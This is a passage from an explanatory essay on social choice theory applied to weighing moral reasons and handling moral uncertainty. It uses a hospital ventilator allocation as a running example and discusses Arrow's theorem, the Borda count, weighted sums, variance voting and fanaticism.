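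Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that changing the rule can't in general solve the problem. Let F be a rule that picks exactly one winner from every profile of rankings without ties. F is *strategy-proof* if no voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ballot. In symbols, F(Pᵢ′, P₋ᵢ) Pᵢ F(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) never holds, where Pᵢ is voter i's true ranking, Pᵢ′ is any other ballot and P₋ᵢ is everyone else's ballots. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is that if at least three options can win, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, which always elect the favourite of one particular voter.

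Reasons can't misreport anything, so the theorem is no objection to any rule for combining them. This removes one of the main complaints against the Borda count. The doctors who supply the scores can misreport them, though. If the doctor who scores urgency wants B to win, a strategy-proof rule would make it safe for her to report that she prefers B, but the hospital needs her to report whose case is most urgent. The hospital would do better to check her scores than to change the voting rule.

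### Should reasons have equal votes?

May's argument for majority rule assumes anonymity, which means treating all voters alike. That assumption is doubtful when the voters are reasons, since equal votes made saving a child's life tie with keeping a promise. The best defence of equal votes is that the modeller can't tell which reasons are weightier, but this is seldom true of every reason on the list.

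When the voters are persons, fairness supports anonymity. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, gives another argument for it. He considers the view that moral facts consist in what a community of rational, well-informed and impartial people, called ideal advisors, would prefer. The advisors count equally because their preferences together make up the moral facts. If their preferences were only evidence of facts that hold independently of them, some advisors might be better judges than others and deserve more weight. Moral survey respondents are not ideal advisors and their answers are at best evidence, so a modeller who counts them equally has to appeal to fairness or to ignorance of who judges best.

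Giving the reasons unequal votes does not avoid Arrow's theorem, because the theorem requires only that no voter is a dictator. If the hospital gives urgency 40 per cent of the votes, benefit 35 per cent and waiting time 25 per cent, A still beats B (65 to 35), B still beats C (75 to 25) and C still beats A (60 to 40). The cycle remains as long as each reason has less than half the votes, and a reason with more than half is a dictator.

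Non-dictatorship suits a model in which no reason settles the matter alone. Morreau (2013) gives a parallel from science in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*. Scientists have to balance fit against simplicity rather than always choose the theory that best fits the data, because data contain errors, and a complicated theory that fits every error will predict new data badly.

Even so, a dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any special power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-member committee in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. Zelig is on the winning side of every majority vote, so he is a dictator by Arrow's definition although he only follows. A reason could be a dictator in the same way if it agreed with another reason in every case the hospital meets. The non-dictatorship condition serves its purpose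 only if the profiles vary enough for the reason to sometimes disagree with all the others.

Neutrality is easier to accept for reasons than for persons. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and they vote on whether to transfer money from Peter to Paul. Paul votes for the transfer and Peter votes against it. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, they would vote the same way, because each would still want more for himself. A rule that uses only the votes and treats all options alike would therefore have to judge both transfers alike. When the voters are reasons, equality can have its own ballot, which supports the transfer to the poor man and opposes the transfer to the rich one. A presumption against actively harming people can also have a ballot, so the rule itself doesn't need to favour the passive option.

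Weak Pareto holds for reasons if the list of reasons is complete, since an option that is worse in every relevant respect has nothing to recommend it. Among persons, whether it holds depends on what their preferences are. Adler accepts it for ideal advisors because the relevant facts consist in the advisors' own preferences, so the advisors can't all be wrong about them, as a group of ordinary people could be.

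### Which profiles can arise

Three patients can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three reasons have 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles. Unrestricted domain requires a voting rule to give a result for every one of them. Hurley objected that a moral value can rank the same options in only one way. Morreau uses a simple model of science to show how much difference fixed rankings can make. The model has two criteria, simplicity and fit to data. With seven theories to compare, an unrestricted domain would contain more than 2.2 billion profiles. In one version of his model, at most 511 can arise, because the theories' order of simplicity never changes and there are only 511 possible sets of data.

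In the hospital example, whether the rankings are fixed depends on how the modeller describes the options. If an option is "give the ventilator to patient A", the urgency ranking could have been different, because A might have been less ill. If the description also includes A's medical condition and time on the waiting list, the urgency ranking is fixed. Hurley's objection therefore works only for fully described options.

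Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, conceded to Morreau that unrestricted domain is too strong a requirement when a criterion's ranking is fixed, but pointed out that Arrow's other conditions can still conflict on much smaller domains. He considered two criteria, one with a fixed ranking and one that can rank the options in any way, and found no existing theorem that covered the case. The economist John Weymark gave him a partial answer. If neither criterion allows ties, some rule meets the other conditions, but under any such rule a single criterion dictates the order of at least one pair among any three options. This is less bad than one criterion dictating the order of every pair, but it is still undesirable in a method for weighing reasons.

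Impossibility can also return when there is only one profile. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, replaced independence with a condition on pairs within a profile. If the voters compare x with y exactly as they compare z with w, the result must order both pairs in the same way. Morreau likewise proves a variant of Arrow's theorem for "rich" domains, which are roughly those where the criteria order different options in many different ways. He finds a rich domain even in his simple model. A hospital that ranks hundreds of patients could easily have this variety, although no patient's scores ever change. To reject the condition on pairs, the doctors would have to explain why the same pattern of reasons favours one patient in one pair but not the corresponding patient in another. The natural explanation is that the reasons differ in strength, which rankings leave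 out.

Some decisions have a structure that prevents cycles. Ballots are *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line and each ballot ranks them lower the further they are from its favourite on either side. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that with an odd number of single-peaked ballots, pairwise majority always gives an ordering, and that the favourite of the median voter comes first. For example, suppose a hospital has to choose its visiting hours during an outbreak:

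| Reason | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Infection control | None, two hours, all day |
| Patients' comfort | All day, two hours, none |
| Staff workload | Two hours, none, all day |

Two hours beats each alternative by 2 to 1. The ventilator ballots can't be single-peaked under any ordering of the patients. If they were, the patient in the middle of the order would never come last on a ballot, but each patient comes last on one.

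The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by List and others with evidence that discussion sometimes makes people's ballots more nearly single-peaked. Reasons don't change after discussion, but a modeller can often tell in advance whether the options lie along a line.

### Does it matter who else is on the ward?

Arrow illustrated his independence condition with a candidate who dies after voters have cast their ballots. The example removes an option while preferences stay the same, whereas the condition compares two profiles with the same options. The Borda count fails in both situations. In the five-ballot example, A overtakes B if we delete C, and also if we keep C and swap it with B on two of the ballots that favour A, although no voter changes their ranking of A and B.

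The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence because voting methods that violate it are open to gross manipulation. That argument does not apply to reasons, but Adler gives one that does. If a government is comparing a policy that makes people happier with one that gives them more liberty, it would be odd if the answer depended on whether it was also considering a public health policy. Which of two options is better seems to depend only on those two. Adler limits this claim to comparisons, because whether an act is right can depend on everything else the agent could have done.

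Adding a fourth patient shows how odd the alternative can be. Patient D arrives with scores of 7 for urgency, 8 for benefit and 3 for waiting time. The ballots become A, B, D, C for urgency; B, D, C, A for benefit; and C, A, B, D for waiting time. B now has 6 Borda points, A has 5, C has 4 and D has 3. D's arrival has broken the three-way tie and given B the ventilator, even though D is worse than B on every reason and should not get it ahead of B. If D had instead been slightly worse than A on every reason, A would have won. A person who controls which patients are compared can therefore control the result without anyone misreporting a score.

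Gerry Mackie has argued that an option may be relevant in the ordinary sense even when Arrow's condition excludes it. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, how voters ranked a third candidate, Ralph Nader, may be evidence of how they compared George W. Bush and Al Gore. This is the informational defence of the Borda count again. It is stronger in an election, where rankings may be all we have, than in the hospital, where the doctors can look at the scores themselves instead of guessing at strength from the positions of other patients.

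The economist Marc Fleurbaey's objection to independence also applies mainly when the voters are persons. If Ann has ten apples and two oranges and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, whether either envies the other depends on how each ranks this distribution against one in which they swap baskets. If freedom from envy makes a distribution better, comparing two distributions requires knowing people's preferences about other distributions too. In a reason-based model, freedom from envy can be one of the reasons that vote. Its ballot already takes the swapped baskets into account, so the voting rule doesn't have to.

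### Unanimity among persons

Adler drops Arrow's requirement that the overall ranking be complete, so two options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He keeps unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, anonymity and independence, and adds that if every advisor ranks x at least as high as y, the overall ranking must too. With more than two options, exactly one rule meets these conditions, which Adler calls the Unanimity Rule: x R y if and only if x Rᵢ y for every i. Under this rule, one option is better than another only when at least one advisor prefers it and none prefers the other. If 300 advisors prefer x and one prefers y, the two are incomparable.

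This result depends on how widely the advisors could disagree. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully rational people would all have the same preferences, which would leave nothing to aggregate. Adler replies that it is also reasonable to think of rationality as mere consistency, which allows people to start from different values and continue to disagree. He thinks the possible range of disagreement depends on the options. If the options differ only in how many babies are tortured (none, 10 or 100,000), it is hard to believe that any ideal advisor would prefer the largest number. But every ranking seems possible when the options are a physical injury, a loss of liberty and a period of suffering.

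Majority rule meets all of the same conditions when the possible rankings are limited enough, for instance when they are single-peaked and the number of advisors is odd. But Adler also finds it plausible that the same pattern of preferences should give the same result on every menu. This requirement extends the Unanimity Rule to all menus with more than two options, provided that each size of menu includes at least one on which the advisors could disagree in every possible way. A theorist who thinks this makes too many options incomparable has a motive to give up independence, and Adler accepts that doing so could be reasonable despite its intuitive appeal.

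Each of patients A, B and C does better than each of the others on at least one of the hospital's three reasons, so the Unanimity Rule ranks none of them above another and can't help the doctors choose among them. It does rank D below B, and if the doctors use it to remove D before counting Borda points, D's arrival no longer causes B to get the ventilator.

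## Reasons of unequal strength

On the urgency ballot, patient A ranks above B, and B above C. The doctors' urgency scores were 9, 8 and 2, but scores of 9, 3 and 2 would have produced the same ballot. With the actual scores, the totals over urgency, benefit and waiting time are 18 for A, 21 for B and 15 for C. If B's urgency were 3, B's total would fall to 16 and A would have the highest total. A rule that uses only the ballots must produce the same result in both cases.

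Ranking the options by each reason leaves out how much better one option is than another and how much each reason matters. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, distinguish several kinds of scale. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order means anything, so scores of 9, 8, 2 and 9, 3, 2 are interchangeable. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the ratio between two differences also means something. If A, B and C score 9, 8 and 2 for urgency on such a scale, B's lead over C is six times A's lead over B. Replacing every score x with kx + c, where k is positive, preserves these ratios.

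Even with interval scales, the doctors have to decide how much a point on one scale is worth on another before they can add the scores. If they scored waiting time out of 100 and left the other scores out of 10, the totals would be 63, 57 and 87, and C would win even though C's waiting time had not changed.

### Weights, priorities and sums

Giving the reasons unequal votes can restore some of the missing information. If urgency, benefit and waiting time get 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the vote, pairwise majority still produces a cycle, but the Borda count no longer produces a tie. Multiplying each reason's points by its percentage gives B 110 points, A 105 and C 85. If the percentages are 30, 30 and 40, C wins with 110 points to A's 100 and B's 90. The percentages represent the importance of each reason, but not the size of the gaps between patients. On the urgency ballot, A is still one Borda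 point ahead of B, and B one point ahead of C, although the gaps in their urgency scores are 1 and 6.

The doctors could instead rank the reasons by priority, as in the rule that chose A, which used benefit and waiting time only to break ties in urgency. They then wouldn't have to decide how much more urgency matters than benefit, but they would have to accept that no difference in benefit could make up for A's one-point lead in urgency.

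A weighted sum uses the most information. The doctors multiply each score by the weight of its reason and add the results. With equal weights, B wins. If waiting time has weight w and the other two reasons have weight 1, the totals are 13 + 5w for A, 17 + 4w for B and 7 + 8w for C, so C wins once w is above 2.5. If urgency has the larger weight instead, A overtakes B once that weight is above 4. Doctors who disagree about the exact weight of one reason may therefore still agree on B.

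| Method | What the doctors need besides the rankings | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, equal votes | Nothing | Three-way tie |
| Borda count, votes of 40, 35 and 25 per cent | Weights | B |
| Strict priority for urgency | An order of priority | A |
| Sum with equal weights | Comparable scores | B |
| Sum with triple weight for waiting time | Comparable scores and weights | C |

The methods also differ in how they treat many small reasons. With equal votes, saving a child's life ties with keeping a promise. If saving the child gets ten votes, it beats one promise but loses to eleven. If it has strict priority, no number of promises can outweigh it. If the strengths of the reasons are added, the result depends on what the promises are, since eleven promises to meet for coffee may add up to less than one promise to deliver medicine.

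### Ranking combinations of reasons

Votes and sums assume that each reason makes its own contribution, whatever other reasons are present. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, do without this assumption. They represent a reason as a proposition that is true of some options and false of others, and write M for the set of reasons that motivate the agent. A *weighing relation*, ≥, then ranks combinations of reasons. Writing R(x) for the set of reasons in M that are true of option x, the agent prefers x to y, or is indifferent, exactly when

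R(x) ≥ R(y).

For example, someone's weighing relation might rank having both enough food and good health above having neither.

The same weighing relation applies whichever reasons motivate the agent, so it also predicts how preferences change when M changes. If a new reason starts to motivate the agent but is true of neither x nor y, then R(x) and R(y) stay the same, and so does the agent's preference between x and y. If exactly the same reasons are true of both options, the agent is indifferent. Dietrich and List mainly aim to explain what people actually prefer, but they note that the theory can also describe the preferences people ought to have, if M contains the reasons that ought to count.

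Votes, weights and priorities are special cases of a weighing relation, at least when each reason is either present or absent. A modeller can rank combinations of reasons by the number of favourable reasons in them, by the total weight of those reasons, or by the most important reason on which the combinations differ. Other weighing relations fit none of these patterns. In the example of the run, heat and rain are each a strong reason to stay at home, but together they are a weaker one. A weighing relation can represent this by ranking a run in both heat and rain above a run in either alone, which is impossible if heat and rain have fixed negative weights that are added together.

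This flexibility makes the relation difficult to specify. Three reasons have 8 possible combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. A hospital's doctors could not rank a million combinations, and their judgements about some would not determine the others without a further assumption, such as that weights add up. All-or-nothing reasons are also awkward for the ventilator scores, because the modeller would need a separate proposition, such as "the patient's urgency is at least 9", to distinguish an urgency of 9 from one of 8.

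### Defeat without a count

The philosopher John Horty uses default rules to model reasons. Each rule links a fact to a conclusion about what to do, and some rules have priority over others. A rule is triggered when its fact is true. A triggered rule loses its force if another triggered rule with higher priority supports an incompatible conclusion. The agent should act on the remaining triggered rules.

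Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis, builds this logic into a simulated robot. The robot uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its task is to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people who have already fallen in and will drown unless it rescues them. Two default rules cover the moral side of the task:

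- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.

When the robot can't obey both rules, it needs a ranking of the two. It learns the rules and their priorities from feedback on particular cases. If it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to rescue them, and it adds the rule. Further feedback can teach it which rule prevails in a conflict. A separate component then makes the robot comply, for example by blocking any movement that would push somebody off the bridge.

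Dargasz reports that in initial tests the robot learned from feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred, though the experiments also revealed limitations. The moral judge was a rule-based program, so the tests show that the robot can recover a consistent set of priorities, but not that people would supply one. Neither rule depends on how many people are involved. If rescue has priority, the robot should push someone off the bridge when that is the only way to reach a drowning person, and it should push three people off if three are in the way. To change that verdict, the judge would have to teach the robot a more specific rule.

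Suppose one rule for allocating the ventilator favours the most urgent patient, a second favours the patient who would benefit most and a third favours the patient who has waited longest. If urgency has the highest priority, A gets the ventilator. If the hospital adds two low-priority rules that also favour B, because B has young children and works as a nurse, most of the rules now favour B. A still gets the ventilator, because none of those rules has priority over urgency.

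A modeller can reproduce a strict order of priority in a voting model by giving the reasons very unequal votes. If urgency gets 4 votes, benefit 2 and waiting time 1, urgency outvotes the other two together. If two patients tie on urgency, benefit outvotes waiting time. In general, each reason needs more votes than all the reasons below it combined. Votes make every pair of reasons comparable, however, whereas the priorities in default logic can be incomplete. If neither of two conflicting rules has priority, the logic gives two acceptable sets of conclusions and leaves the choice between them open.

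The disagreement is about whether lesser reasons can add up to outweigh a stronger one. Priorities are appropriate when they should not, as when any number of coffee dates is weighed against a child's life. Priorities are less appropriate for urgency and benefit, since most doctors would presumably let a large enough difference in benefit outweigh a small difference in urgency. A model can use both methods by ranking groups of reasons and taking a vote or a sum within each group.

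### Wedgwood's argument for adding

Wedgwood argues that reasons always combine by addition. He adapts a theorem about people's preferences that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, and society's, meet the axioms of expected utility theory, so that the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that society respects unanimous preferences. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

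Wedgwood replaces persons with values, such as fairness and self-interest, and replaces social utility with the amount of reason there is for an option, all things considered. He starts from his view that reasons are grounded in values and that values compare options, and adds three further premises:

- *Expected value*: each value, and the overall verdict, has an interval scale and assesses uncertain prospects by their expected value, using the same probabilities.
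- *Pareto indifference*: if every value favours x and y equally, there is equal reason for both overall.
- *Pareto preference*: if every value favours x at least as strongly as y, and at least one favours it more strongly, there is more reason for x overall.

A small example shows where the addition comes from. Suppose that an act can achieve fairness fully, for a score of 10, or not at all, for a score of 0, and likewise for kindness. Compare two bets on a fair coin. The first achieves only fairness on heads and only kindness on tails, while the second achieves both on heads and neither on tails. Each bet has an expected score of 5 for fairness and 5 for kindness, so by Pareto indifference they are equally good. If U(f, k) is the overall value of an act with scores f and k, then

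½U(10, 0) + ½U(0, 10) = ½U(10, 10) + ½U(0, 0),

and therefore

U(10, 10) − U(0, 10) = U(10, 0) − U(0, 0).

Fairness adds the same amount whether or not the act is also kind. Applying the same reasoning to all possible scores leaves only weighted sums, and Pareto preference requires the weights to be positive.

Someone could reject this conclusion by denying that the two bets are equally good. For example, they might prefer the first bet because it is certain to achieve at least one of the values. That preference seems reasonable, and anyone who has it thinks the importance of one value depends on how far an act achieves the other.

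The premise about expected value can also be disputed. Wedgwood supports it by noting that we call things good or bad before we know how they will turn out. A defence lawyer might tell her client, "It's good that the jury has reached their verdict so quickly", without knowing what the verdict is. He suggests that a value includes assessments of uncertain prospects, and that these assessments arguably have to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. MacAskill and colleagues note that common-sense intuitions sometimes conflict with those axioms. In the Allais paradox, many people choose between gambles in a way that fits no assignment of utilities. A moral view that stays close to common sense may therefore lack an interval scale of this kind.

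Wedgwood himself raises a problem about risk. If well-being is the only value at stake, 100 units for certain and an even chance of 200 or nothing have the same expected well-being. Pareto indifference seems to imply that there is equal reason for both, yet a cautious person could reasonably prefer the certain 100. He replies by distinguishing the amount of a value from how strongly that value favours an option. The strength may increase more slowly as the amount increases. In an invented example where strength is the square root of the amount, the certain option has a strength of 10 and the gamble has an expected strength of about 7. The theorem then adds expected strengths instead of expected amounts.

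It is convenient to state the result in terms of reasons *against* an option. Let mᵢ(x) be the amount by which x falls short of the best available option on value i, and let αᵢ be the weight of that value. The total reason against x is

α₁m₁(x) + α₂m₂(x) + … + αₙmₙ(x),

and the agent should choose an option for which this total is lowest. With equal weights, and treating the doctors' scores as strengths, patient A falls short by 0, 5 and 3 points, for a total of 8. B falls short by 1, 0 and 4, for a total of 5, and C by 7, 4 and 0, for a total of 11. B wins again. Removing C would change the totals for A and B to 5 and 2, but the difference between them would still be 3. As long as the weights stay fixed, the comparison between two patients doesn't depend on who else needs the ventilator.

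The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Wedgwood thinks that the values have no common scale, so the weights have to come from the agent's practical judgement of how important each value is. He leaves open whether there is one correct set of weights or a range of legitimate ones. If there is a range, a saint who gives more weight to moral values and someone who gives more weight to their own interests may be equally reasonable. In the hospital case, suppose that waiting time may legitimately weigh between one and three times as much as each of the other reasons. Then the doctors may give the ventilator to B or to C, but not to A. Wedgwood accepts that some agents may be unable to assign any definite weights, and doesn't try to settle what they should do.

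To accommodate holists, Wedgwood allows the weights to depend on context, so that one value might normally override a second, but not when a third is at stake. But if the weights could change freely from case to case, almost any verdict would fit a weighted sum, because when each of two options is better on at least one value, some positive weights favour one option and others favour the other. The theorem is therefore useful to a modeller only if the weights stay fixed across many cases, or change in ways the modeller can specify in advance.

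If Wedgwood's premises hold, a model that keeps only ballots discards information that the right verdict depends on. But if the doctors can only rank the patients, they lack the interval scales the theorem requires, and the rankings may be the best information they have.

### Moral theories with credences for votes

The same problem arises for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has pointed out that some theories give scales, some give only rankings, and some only sort options into classes such as permissible and impermissible. MacAskill and colleagues use Kant's theory as an example of one that gives only a ranking. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues don't think it makes sense to ask which of these two differences is larger.

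When every theory has an interval scale and the units are comparable, MacAskill and colleagues recommend adding up the values the theories assign to each option, weighting each theory by the person's credence in it. Several philosophers concluded that without comparable units there was no sensible way to take the less likely theories into account, and one recommended following the most probable theory. In 2016 MacAskill argued that voting theory offers an alternative. Each theory's ranking of the options counts as a ballot, weighted by the person's credence in the theory.

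Consider Julia, a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent. A crowd outside wants a conviction and will riot, killing several people, if she acquits him. She can convict, acquit or call for a retrial, which would probably avoid the riot. Her credences are:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial, acquit, convict |
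| A deontological theory | 31% | Acquit, retrial, convict |

If she follows the most probable theory, she convicts a man she believes to be innocent. But she is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and she thinks it almost as likely to be best as a conviction is. The Borda count gives the retrial 134 points, acquittal 96 and conviction 70. The retrial also wins by pairwise majority, 65 to 35 against conviction and 69 to 31 against acquittal.

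MacAskill and colleagues have a general argument for preferring the Borda count to rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. They require that becoming more confident in a theory should never make the result worse according to that theory. Suppose that a military commander has four options, P, Q, R and S, and that new arguments increase her credence in the last of five theories:

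| Ranking, best to worst | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| S, P, Q, R | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| S, P, R, Q | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Q, R, S, P | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| R, S, Q, P | 1/16 | 5/20 |

The Simpson–Kramer rule picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. It picks S before the change and Q afterwards, although the theory that gained credence ranks S above Q. Every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can fail in this way. Under the Borda count, the winner changes from P to S, which the same theory ranks above P.

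Among rules that give points for each position on a ballot and add them up, only the Borda count meets a condition called Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if, for every pair, the person thinks each option is equally likely to be the better one. Cancellation is not obviously right. Suppose someone splits their credence equally between a theory that ranks the options x, y, z and one that ranks them z, y, x. Cancellation requires a tie, but y looks like a good compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring y would be a kind of risk aversion, and that they recommend neutrality about risk when scales are available. This reply will not persuade people who reject that recommendation.

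One of their supporting cases is also weaker than it looks. A manager must choose among three job applicants and has credences of 30, 30 and 40 per cent in three theories, whose rankings form the same cycle as the hospital's. They argue that the ranking with the highest credence should prevail, because the three rankings are rotations of one another. This selects C, as does the Borda count. But if the credences are 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the same argument selects A, whereas the Borda count selects B.

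In 2019 Tarsney replied that the Borda count implicitly turns rankings into scales, because it treats every step down a ballot as equally large even if the size of a step has no meaning in the theory. He also objected that the result depends on how one divides the options. Suppose a woman has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which she should keep a promise and 40 per cent in one on which she should help a stranger instead. With two options, keeping the promise wins. She then notices that she could help the stranger today or, slightly worse, tomorrow. Keeping the promise now gets 2 × 60 = 120 points, while helping today gets 60 + 2 × 40 = 140 and wins.

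MacAskill's solution is to measure how much of the range of possible actions each option represents, so that dividing an option also divides its influence. Tarsney doubts there is any natural way to define such a measure. He prefers the *uncovered set*, which removes an option if another option beats it by pairwise majority and also, roughly, beats everything the first option beats. In the example, keeping the promise beats both ways of helping, so dividing the second option changes nothing. For patients A, B and C, however, the uncovered set contains all three, because each beats a patient that the others do not. The method therefore avoids a questionable decision here only because it doesn't choose among them.

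Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* argues that approaches that avoid comparing theories, including the Borda count, can also recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person takes seriously. Suppose a person gives three theories equal credence and decides three times whether to act. Each time, acting is better by 1 unit according to two theories and worse by 3 according to the third, which is a different theory on each occasion. With two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so the person acts all three times. Compared with never acting, the result according to each theory is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Similarly, a hospital that repeatedly decides by counting reasons without weighing them could end up with a worse result according to every one of those reasons.

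The formal results also apply to reasons, and MacAskill and colleagues allow that their "theories" may be single moral considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. But a credence in a theory is different from the weight of a reason. Julia has 31 per cent credence in the deontological theory, so she thinks it is probably false, and she would stop counting it if she became certain that it was. The doctors may give waiting time 25 per cent of the votes while being certain that it matters. New evidence about which theory is true is therefore no reason for them to change the weights of considerations they already accept.

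### Proportional say and splitting a theory

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested such votes in simulations. They propose *proportional say*, the principle that a theory's influence should depend on the agent's credence in it and not on the scale of its numbers. One way to follow this principle is to give each theory the same budget of votes during a task and multiply its votes by the agent's credence in it. They call this Nash voting and train a separate learning program to vote on each theory's behalf.

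Their test cases were versions of the runaway trolley. In one, the agent could let the trolley hit a large group, divert it towards two people, or push a large man in front of it. The utilitarian theory ranked pushing the man highest and the deontological theory ranked doing nothing highest, which left diverting the trolley as a compromise. Nash voting almost never chose the compromise, because each program used its whole budget on its top-ranked option.

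Ecoffet and Lehman therefore also tested *variance voting*, which calculates votes from each theory's actual values. For a single decision, it takes the value of option x under theory i, subtracts the theory's average μᵢ over all the options, divides by the standard deviation σᵢ, which measures how spread out the values are, and multiplies by the credence Cᵢ. The option with the highest total wins:

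V(x) = Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

This method chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close. It would also prevent a change of units from affecting the hospital's decision. With equal weights for the three reasons, and leaving out the constant factor, B gets 0.95, A gets −0.46 and C gets −0.49, whether waiting time is out of 10 or out of 100.

The drawback is that adding an option that no theory favours can change the winner. In the basic trolley case, the agent can divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit X people. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that is terrible under both theories, with a value of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. If X is 10 and the method uses the spread within this one decision, each theory favours its preferred option by 2 units before the addition. Afterwards, the utilitarian preference shrinks to 0.06 and the deontological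 one to 0.22, so with equal credences the agent does nothing. Removing an option that every theory ranks last would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend the solution to more complex ones.

It also matters whether credences multiply the votes or the budgets. Suppose an agent has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in deontology, and casting v votes uses v² of the budget. If credences determine the budgets, utilitarianism can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes for diverting the trolley, and deontology can cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 against. If the designer then divides deontology into two forms that agree about the trolley, and gives each 20 per cent credence, together they can cast 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes against. A distinction that is irrelevant to the case has reversed the verdict.

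If the credences multiply the votes instead, the two forms have a combined weight of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the same as before. Ecoffet and Lehman use this version for that reason. Following the most probable theory has a similar flaw, since dividing utilitarianism into two forms with 30 per cent credence each would make deontology the most probable.

A hospital can take the same precaution when it divides "benefit" into years of life and quality of life. If the two new reasons split its weight and both rank the patients in the same order as benefit did, a weighted vote gives the same result. The doctors still can't learn from this how much weight benefit should have had.

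### When one extreme value decides the sum

Weighted sums have a problem of their own, which philosophers call *fanaticism*: a theory that gives options extreme values can determine the result even if the agent is almost certain that it is false. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one collapsed person. The room on the left has four residents, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. The robot's theories give these values:

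| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted sum | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes to the right, as deontology recommends. Szabo and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of theories and actions, adding theories with arbitrarily little total credence can determine the order of the actions. The proof relies on making the differences between the new theories' values large enough.

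Variance voting would prevent this by rescaling the values. Szabo and colleagues resist that solution because they assume that the theories are already on a common scale and that the larger numbers represent a real claim about the stakes. They suggest either discarding the most extreme values before taking an average or choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted median. Discarding up to a share k of the credence at each end prevents theories with a total credence of k or less from dominating in this way. The median prevents any group of theories with less than half the credence from doing so. In the example, the robot goes left under the median, and also under the first method if k is 10 per cent. But under the median, a theory with more than half the credence always prevails, however high the stakes are according to the others.

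Another response is to leave the decision partly to chance. Newberry and Ord think the best version of their moral parliament uses *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A theory with 1 per cent credence would then have little influence over most decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman object to using chance when an agent makes decisions repeatedly. If a theory with 0.1 per cent credence favours shutting down the internet forever, and the agent draws lots at every step, the agent will eventually shut it down.

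The hospital's scores stop at 10, so they can't produce an extreme case like the robot's. A reason with 1 per cent of the weight can contribute at most 0.1 points. But this cap is itself a moral judgement, because it limits how much any one reason can matter.

Such a limit is sometimes a mistake when applied to reasons. It is suspicious when a theory that is almost certainly false determines what an agent does, but not when a very strong reason does. Suppose that one option scores 9 for convenience, 9 for cost and −1,000 because it involves torturing someone, while another scores 5 on all three. The median is 9 for the first option and 5 for the second, so an agent who chose by the median would choose the option that involves torture.

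## Classifying options as permissible or impermissible

A rule that labelled every option involving torture impermissible would have stopped the agent who chose by the median from choosing such an option, however well it scored for convenience and cost. Such a rule is a classifier. In its simplest form, a classifier scores each option using only that option's own features and compares the score with a threshold, so an option gets the same label on every menu that contains it.

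An option's own features can include what happened before the decision. Conitzer and colleagues discuss the trust game, in which player 1 receives $100 and can give back any part of it. The experimenter triples the amount she gives back and hands it to player 2, who can return any part of it to her. If she gives up $50, he has $150. Many people probably feel that it would be wrong for him to keep it all after she has trusted him. In an earlier model that Conitzer and colleagues describe, player 2 wants player 1 to get back at least what she gave. If that amount is used as a threshold, returning $50 or more is permissible and returning less is impermissible. The threshold depends on what player 1 did, but not on which other amounts player 2 could return.

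### What a threshold settles

Suppose the hospital sets a threshold for the patients' total scores, which are 18 for A, 21 for B and 15 for C.

| Lowest acceptable total | Permissible recipients |
|---|---|
| 15 or less | A, B and C |
| 16 to 18 | A and B |
| 19 to 21 | B |
| 22 or more | None |

A threshold of 12 therefore accepts all three patients, a threshold of 20 accepts only B, and a threshold of 25 accepts nobody.

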